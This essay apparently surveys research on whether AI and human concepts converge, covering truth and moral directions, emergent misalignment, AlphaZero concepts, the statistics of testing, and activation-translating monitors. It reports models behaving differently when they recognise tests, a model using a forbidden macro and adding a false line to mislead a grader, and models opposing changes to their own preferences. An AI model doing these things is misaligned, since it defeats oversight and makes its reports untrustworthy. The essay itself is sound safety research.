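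Truth seems less unified than harm. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported directions that separate true statements from false ones and work across datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording could explain this. A classifier trained only on the words of statements about cities was right 50% of the time on negated statements about Spanish translations, while the published detectors were right 96% and 99% of the time. The detectors' advantage over wording alone was less clear in two other transfers between datasets.

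*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of truth detectors trained on different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and did not transfer well between tasks. "Orthogonal" may overstate this, since a similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60°, while unrelated directions in high-dimensional spaces are almost exactly 90° apart. Still, a model may have several loosely related directions for truth. If so, a detector moved perfectly to another AI would still fail on the kinds of tasks where it failed before.

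Lie detectors have a similar weakness. *Rift* (2026) tested small models that had been told to lie. A detector trained on English lies worked perfectly in four other languages, but detectors transferred less reliably between model families once true and false answers had the same length.

Studies of broader moral concepts often use moral foundations, a list from psychology of basic concerns such as care and fairness. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that the directions for different foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models seem to have a general representation of moral relevance as well as more specific ones, though all were from the OLMo family. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models separate the foundations in a way that matches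 human labels. But in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' moral judgements changed with the language of the question, and there was little evidence of a shared value structure across languages.

### Recognising harm and avoiding it

A model that represents harm as we do may still not avoid it. *HARC* (2026) compared a direction for harmfulness with a direction for refusal in five model families. The two were separate in all five when the model was processing its response, but when it was processing the user's request, they were clearly separate in Llama and Gemma and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. A model could therefore represent an answer as harmful and still give it.

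People can also have a concept without being motivated by it. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that we have concepts of complete egoism and complete altruism, though our instincts make us neither complete egoists nor complete altruists.

### Models that learn to misbehave

Training a language model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several such models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that these directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, even when the models were trained on different harmful data.

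Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that all of these models started from the same base model. The result therefore shows that different harmful data can change one network in the same way. It does not show that separately trained networks converge on a general concept of bad behaviour.

Nadaf looked for the shared structure in a Qwen model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same replies twice, first describing the speaker as reckless and then as cautious. The differences in its activations overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code. When Nadaf blocked this part of the activations throughout harmful training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the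 narrow bad behaviour, so the broad effect may have disappeared only because the training no longer worked.

Li and colleagues found much less agreement when the harmful data had different formats. In an OLMo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Format mattered even when the content was the same. In a Qwen model, the directions from the medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of 0.46. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

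These findings can be consistent if a model has a general representation of a reckless speaker that some harmful data activate more strongly than others. But Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation, and the two studies extracted their directions differently. Either way, an auditor who found the direction behind one AI's misbehaviour could not assume it would reveal misbehaviour in another.

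### Preferences that grow more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models prefer. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would rather have. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

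*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suspect that overlapping training data cause this, but they did not test this by varying the data. Developers also train their assistants in similar ways, which could have the same effect.

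Part of the rise may reflect less noise. Two weak models with the same underlying preferences would look different if each often answered at random. The larger models were more decisive and consistent, and the largest preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. Their utilities would therefore look more alike even if their underlying preferences were no closer.

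The shared preferences are also not always ones people would want. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models' choices went more strongly against coercive power, which is reassuring, but also more strongly against having their preferences changed.

### Learning human values from similar representations

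*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests whether a learner acquires human values faster if its similarity judgements match people's. For example, a robot penalised for stealing sweets should avoid other thefts without trying them, but only if it represents them as similar to stealing sweets.

The researchers collected people's moral ratings of 50 short descriptions of actions. They also collected judgements of how similar the actions were, both from people and from a range of language models. A simple learning program then used one model's similarity judgements to estimate how people would rate each action. It had 1,000 turns to choose among 25 of the actions, and after each choice it received a noisy version of the human rating. It then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

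Programs that used more human-like measures of similarity chose better actions and fewer immoral ones, both during and after learning. This held for most of the ten values tested, including honesty and fairness. It did not hold when the programs had to learn the number of characters in each description, which is unrelated to values, so human-like measures are not better for every task.

This is good evidence that shared concepts make values easier to teach, but no evidence that they make a system care about those values, because the researchers built the program to seek high ratings. The evidence is also limited because the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States and the actions all concerned justice.

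### Testing the prediction about reflective concepts

Yudkowsky expects AI and human concepts to differ most where a concept's boundary depends on the thinker's own workings, as with values, corrigibility or "easy to understand". Alpman and Altun's results offer a partial test by comparing detectors of unsafe requests with detectors of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user's opinion. Sycophancy depends on the model in a way that the safety of a request does not. The sycophancy detectors lost more accuracy when moved, as Yudkowsky's prediction would suggest.

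But the models may have had the same concepts and behaved differently. On the prompts where the user's opinion conflicted with the right answer, almost all the loss arose because the models gave in on different prompts. Their agreement about when to give in was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people can likewise have the same concept of peer pressure and yield to it on different occasions. Across the full set of prompts, however, about 69% of the loss came from the direction itself, so the models' representations may differ too.

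The evidence on difficulty is also mixed. In Wynn and colleagues' study, difficulty was the only one of the ten values for which more human-like similarities did not significantly help the program judge new actions. They suspect that people differ too much in what they find difficult. However, Alpman and Altun's detectors of hard maths problems worked almost as well when moved from one model to another.

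Both studies measured what people find difficult, which a model can learn from human data as a fact about us. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns the categories an AI would use in its own thinking. It remains largely untested, because none of these studies compares those categories with ours, and all their models learned from human text, which is full of our reflective concepts.

Understanding human concepts does not ensure corrigibility, because a model can understand correction perfectly well and still oppose it. Mazeika and colleagues measured this separately, by testing whether models favour changes to their own preferences. Some people think that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, has learned a general and possibly natural concept of good. If so, Kulveit thinks handing important decisions to such systems is more likely to turn out well. If the concept depends on narrow training conditions,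 their good behaviour so far is a weaker guarantee of how they will behave later.

### Chess concepts without human games

Chess is a better test of what a system learns without human examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. This is strong evidence that a shared task can produce shared concepts, at least in a small world whose rules people wrote.

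Human concepts may be less prominent in the layers where a network decides on its move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested a different program, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Simple detectors recognised concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically 50–65% in deep ones. Accuracy also fell when the back-row pieces started in a random order.

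Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations, but low accuracy shows only that the human concept has become harder to read, not that an alien one has replaced it. Late layers in language models specialise in producing the output, and similarly, a chess network that has already used control of the centre to choose a move may no longer need to represent it separately. The program also plays much worse from random starting positions, so its weaker concepts there are unsurprising.

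Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They compared its activations along good sequences of moves with those along worse alternatives, and searched for a direction *v*, using as few neurons as possible, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻,

where *z*⁺ comes from a good sequence and *z*⁻ from a worse one. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. They also required it to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

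Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They studied more puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on their own.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, so humans can learn some of what AlphaZero had learned beyond human chess. But the percentages are consistent with tests of only 12 or 16 puzzles, and if the tests were that short, the fourth grandmaster solved just one more puzzle than before. Practice, or easier puzzles at the end, could explain part of the improvement. Finding the right move also doesn't prove that a grandmaster has learned AlphaZero's concept, because a different idea could lead to the same move. Schut and colleagues describe one case in which the learning failed.

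### Proofs that experts can follow

Mathematics offers another way to test whether people can learn what an AI knows. If an AI system finds a proof that people had missed, and experts can follow it, that counts against the idea that knowledge beyond ours must be incomprehensible. It is weaker evidence about the AI's own concepts, because a proof has to be written in steps that follow from agreed definitions, and the system could have found the argument in a very different way.

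Mathematicians can also check a formal proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, whether or not anyone understands the argument. In the vault example, the owner has no equivalent program to confirm that the diamond is still there, and so depends on translation.

### The concepts that nobody reports

The grandmasters studied a small, selected group of AlphaZero's chess concepts. Requiring that a weaker network could learn a concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and requiring novelty eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, that leaves about 17, and the grandmasters' scores provide no evidence about the other 983.

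Some of the concepts that failed may have been noise, and others may have been familiar to human players or too specific to a few positions, so they should not all be called alien. The pupil in the teaching test was another neural network, so the test did not directly measure what people can learn. We cannot use the concepts that passed or failed to estimate what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could understand.

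Mathematical results are subject to a similar selection effect. A proof that experts understand is easy to cite as a successful translation, while an idea that the AI could not put into a proof may go unrecorded. Proof checkers make part of this selection measurable. Researchers could take every machine-checked proof from an AI system, including those nobody has managed to follow, and count the proofs that experts can explain after a fixed amount of study. A hospital could not easily do the same with its AI's treatment plans, because if doctors could not understand why a plan was supposed to work, they would have no independent way to tell a discovery from an error before trying it on a patient.

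## How far evidence about typical systems can relax worst-case demands

Doctors who can't judge an AI's plans themselves have to rely on its record. If researchers checked 1,000 of the hospital AI's concepts against the doctors' own and found no mismatch, that would be encouraging, but it would prove less than it seems to.

### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the share of the AI's concepts that are mismatched. If researchers pick concepts at random and independently, the chance that *n* tests find no mismatch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

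(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.3%. The true failure rate could be zero, but a rate of 0.2% would also produce no failures about 14% of the time. Passing 10,000 tests would lower the bound to 0.03%, and no finite number of tests would lower it to zero.

The bound also applies only to the population the researchers sampled from. If they test a thousand concepts from one hospital AI, they have a large sample of that AI's concepts but have tested only one of the AIs that training might have produced. Even if they trained 100 networks and all passed, up to 3% of the networks that the same procedure produces could still fail.

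Researchers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the system came to failing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how risky each query in a test set is. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to predict the chance that a batch of new queries includes one whose risk exceeds a danger threshold. Forecasts based on 30% of a set of 7,725 queries were reliable for the other 70%.

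Forecasting much further ahead is harder. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000. The better of its two methods had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale (the other's was 2.37), so its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of five or more. Such forecasts also assume that new queries come from the same source as the tested ones, which is false when an AI is searching for unusual plans.

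### What search does to a small error rate

Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a mismatch between the AI's concept of health and the doctors'. If the AI draws 10,000 plans independently, an average of ten will exploit the mismatch, and the chance that none will is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

The AI might still choose one of the 9,990 plans that don't exploit the mismatch. If exploiting the mismatch doesn't affect a plan's score, the highest-scoring plan has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being an exploit as any other. But exploits often score well. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and exploiting the mismatch adds three standard deviations, a boost like the one permanent sedation would get. The highest-scoring plan is then an exploit about 86% of the time.

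To keep the chance of any exploit among *N* plans below δ, the exploit rate per plan has to be below about δ/*N*. Showing this takes roughly 3*N*/δ tests with no exploits. For 10,000 plans and a 1% chance, that is three million tests, each needing someone who knows the right answer.

A real optimiser may need even fewer attempts to find an exploit, because it doesn't have to draw plans independently. It can keep improving whichever plan scores best, much as attackers adjust a picture step by step until a classifier mislabels it.

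### Tests that resemble one another

The 3/*n* rule also gives too low a bound on the failure rate when the tests are not independent. For example, the 7,725 queries in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. If a model passed 7,725 independent tests, the bound would be about 0.04%. But if all 25 paraphrases of a query passed or failed together, there would be only 309 independent tests, and the bound would be about 1%.

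Networks can also be near-duplicates of one another. If ten hospital AIs have all learned the same shortcut, testing all ten reveals little more than testing one. So the agreement between networks that optimists cite as evidence of shared concepts also makes the tests less independent.

A system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition by subtracting a direction associated with it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. More tests of the original kind would have lowered the statistical bound on the rate of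 misaligned behaviour without revealing the problem.

Future systems pose a further difficulty because nobody can sample them yet. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A good record of catching problems in the older models' written reasoning would have overstated how well the same monitoring would work on the newer ones.

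We could predict new systems better if we knew why existing ones share our concepts than if we had only their track record. If Huh and colleagues are right that capability drives convergence, later systems should match us better than today's do. But newer language models didn't match vision models as closely as their benchmark results predicted, and the most accurate image classifiers became less brain-like. This explanation is therefore too uncertain to support predictions about systems the record doesn't cover.

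### Whether anyone can meet the worst-case standard

Optimists can reply that a worst-case solution may not exist. One argument for this is about automated ontology identification, a procedure that would find human concepts inside an AI from only a limited set of labelled examples.

Imagine a procedure for training the reporter in the diamond vault. People supply answers for a set of easy cases, and the procedure produces a reporter with two guarantees:

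- It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Any new "yes" must be correct, so trainers can add that case to the easy set and run the procedure again. They may have to train a new predictor each time, perhaps on different sensor data. If they can always find a suitable one, a guarantee of going one step beyond human understanding is enough to cover every case, because the process stops only when the reporters together answer them all correctly.

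This seems too optimistic, because how people revise their concepts in unfamiliar situations depends on what they want. Suppose an AI surgeon turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because it can no longer use ordinary food. But a mirror-image diamond would still be as good as the original. To know that the reversal matters for "healthy dog" but not for "diamond in the vault", a reporter has to know what people want from dogs and diamonds. The easy cases contained only factual questions, so it is unclear where the reporter could have learned this. It could refuse to judge unfamiliar cases where people would revise their concepts, but identifying those cases also requires knowing what people value.

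The argument's proponents acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and critics have found several gaps. One is that a program could keep handling new cases forever without ever handling a difficult one. For example, a program that judges whether short essays are about astrology could handle slightly longer ones by ignoring one blank space at the end, then two, and so on.

The argument also depends on a perfect guarantee. If each new "yes" is 99.9% certain and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label after 1,000 rounds is 63%. A procedure with this weaker guarantee could be useful for a few steps even if it couldn't be extended indefinitely.

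Another reply is that the reporter doesn't have to settle every case. It could answer "unclear" when someone grinds the diamond to dust, and the AI could choose only plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. Christiano and colleagues similarly limit their problem to straightforward facts about the world. This may not be enough, because a case can seem clear to people who don't know what to ask, as with the mirror-image dog.

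Training on human text weakens the argument further. Human writing contains a lot of information about what people want from dogs, so a predictor trained on it need not get all of that information from the easy cases. Evidence that AI systems represent human values gives optimists a reason for hope here, though not a guarantee.

Even if the argument is right, it rules out only an automatic procedure that gives an absolute guarantee from limited examples. People could still study a network part by part and learn its concepts themselves. The argument also wouldn't make a weaker standard safe. If nobody can guarantee that a hospital AI's concept of health will hold up under strong optimisation, the hospital could limit how strongly the AI optimises.

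### Concepts that are close enough

Optimists can also reply that an AI's concepts need only be accurate enough for its task. Let *u*(*x*) be the doctors' rating of plan *x* and *v*(*x*) the AI's. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every plan the AI can choose. The AI may overrate its favourite plan by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so

*u*(AI's choice) ≥ *u*(best plan) − 2ε.

If ε is small, the AI's choice is nearly as good as the best available, however strange its concepts are.

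Similarity scores mostly measure average agreement, but the formula's guarantee depends on ε, the largest disagreement over all the available plans. In the earlier sedation example, the two ratings were identical for doses up to 3. An AI limited to those doses would choose 3, which is also the doctors' favourite. If the AI could choose any dose up to 10, ε would be 14, so the formula would guarantee almost nothing. The AI would then choose a dose 7 points worse than the best one.

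This reply therefore still needs a worst-case bound, but a much more manageable one. The bound has to cover every plan that one AI can choose, rather than every AI that training could produce, and developers can reduce the number of plans available to it.

Mistakes may be acceptable when stakes are low. If an AI books 10,000 follow-up appointments and gets 0.3% of them wrong, 30 patients have to rebook, and staff can use their complaints to correct the system. This works when people notice errors and can undo them before they add up. People wouldn't notice the error in permanent sedation, because the patient can't complain and the chart looks good.

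### Research priorities and the length of a translation

Evidence about typical systems is most useful for deciding which research to do first. Funders can reverse a poor choice, though they can't recover the lost time. Evidence of convergence is a good reason to spend more on finding human concepts in today's networks and less on methods for networks with completely alien concepts. It is a weaker reason to abandon those methods, which developers could need at short notice.

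Some major research groups have changed their priorities for practical reasons that don't depend on whether networks converge on human concepts. Nanda and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on problems where it can measure progress directly. Lindsey reports a similar move at Anthropic, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that recent models have misbehaved in ways that researchers urgently need to explain.

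Evidence about real networks can also change how long researchers expect a translation between an AI's concepts and ours to be. Some of the most optimistic evidence comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers found curve detectors, doesn't fit the common explanation that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have too few neurons to give each concept its own.

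Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's architecture and says weak research tools made them look worse. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata says researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

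If this is right, researchers could often study neurons directly instead of relying on sparse autoencoders, whose features partly depend on their random initialization. Shorter translations would also be more likely. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and a harmful plan could depend on the neurons that remain obscure. The result also fits Kulveit's view, because it came from a change of architecture.

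Evidence about typical systems doesn't put an upper limit on how long a translation could be, so in the worst case an honest translator could still become more complicated than a simulator of human beliefs. Developers can reasonably plan for short translations, but they should measure how well each one works before relying on it.

### Tools that move between models

If networks share concepts, developers may not have to build every safety tool from scratch. Alpman and Altun moved detectors of unsafe requests between language models with almost no loss of accuracy. Detectors of sycophancy and truth lost more accuracy, so a good result for one concept does not by itself justify moving detectors of another.

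Retesting a tool is usually much easier than building it. A hospital could test a transferred detector on 300 independent, correctly labelled cases from its own AI. If the detector made no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for similar cases would be 1%. The evidence can therefore relax the demand to build a new detector for each model, but a transferred detector still has to be tested on each model.

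### Monitoring with activations translated into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that translates a language model's activations into ordinary text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser *V* turns an activation vector *h* into a short description, and the reconstructor *R* tries to recover *h* from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

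‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

The idea is that if another network can rebuild the activations from a description, the description must contain much of the information in them. The trained translators recovered 60–80% of the variance.

The tool has helped researchers investigate real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian long before it wrote any Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a programming shortcut, after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions portrayed this as a way to mislead a grader, though the model had written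 nothing about misleading one.

But the descriptions also contain many false statements. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the translator for Opus 4.6 was correct roughly 64% of the time on a text's themes, 28% on named people or things, and 24% on details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any finding by other methods. They could check only statements about the text the model had read, because nobody has a verified account of what the model was thinking.

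The training goal doesn't prevent the problem. Before the main training, both parts learn from descriptions that Claude writes after reading a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared a translator that started from Claude's best guesses with one that started from deliberately false descriptions.

| Starting descriptions | Variance recovered | Plausible statements after training |
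|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

The two translators are a practical example of the two-reporter problem in the vault, because their training scores are nearly the same but their translations differ. Both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of their success at reconstruction. The experiment used a small, older model, and even its better translator was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The experiment still shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence of a truthful translation.

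Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs in production on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is a reasonable use of a method that usually works. If a hospital adds a monitor that catches half of the harmful plans its other checks miss, half as many get through, provided staff don't relax the other checks. If the monitor were the only defence, the hospital would need to know how it performs on the plans most likely to get past it.

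### Systems that optimise hard

Evidence about typical systems does not justify relaxing the demand for assurance when a system searches through very large numbers of plans and the consequences are irreversible. If 1,000 tested plans contain no exploits, the true rate of exploits could still be 0.3%, or about 30 in 10,000 new plans. If all 30 score above every honest plan, an AI that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose an exploit.

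Developers can make the same record more useful by limiting how hard the AI optimises. The AI could draw 10,000 plans, rank them, and choose at random from the best 1,000, which is called quantilisation. Even if all 30 exploits were among those 1,000, the chance of choosing one would be 3%.

| The AI chooses at random from | Highest chance of an exploit, if 30 of 10,000 plans are exploits |
|---|---|
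| All 10,000 plans | 0.3% |
| The best 1,000 | 3% |
| The best 100 | 30% |
| The best 30 or fewer | 100% |

The hospital would give up some of the benefit of the very best plans in return. A 3% risk would still be far too high for irreversible treatment, so the hospital would also need a longer clean record or other safeguards. Doctors would have to judge the sampled plans correctly, and the AI would have to keep generating plans in the way they had tested. If developers changed how it generates plans, the 0.3% bound would no longer apply.
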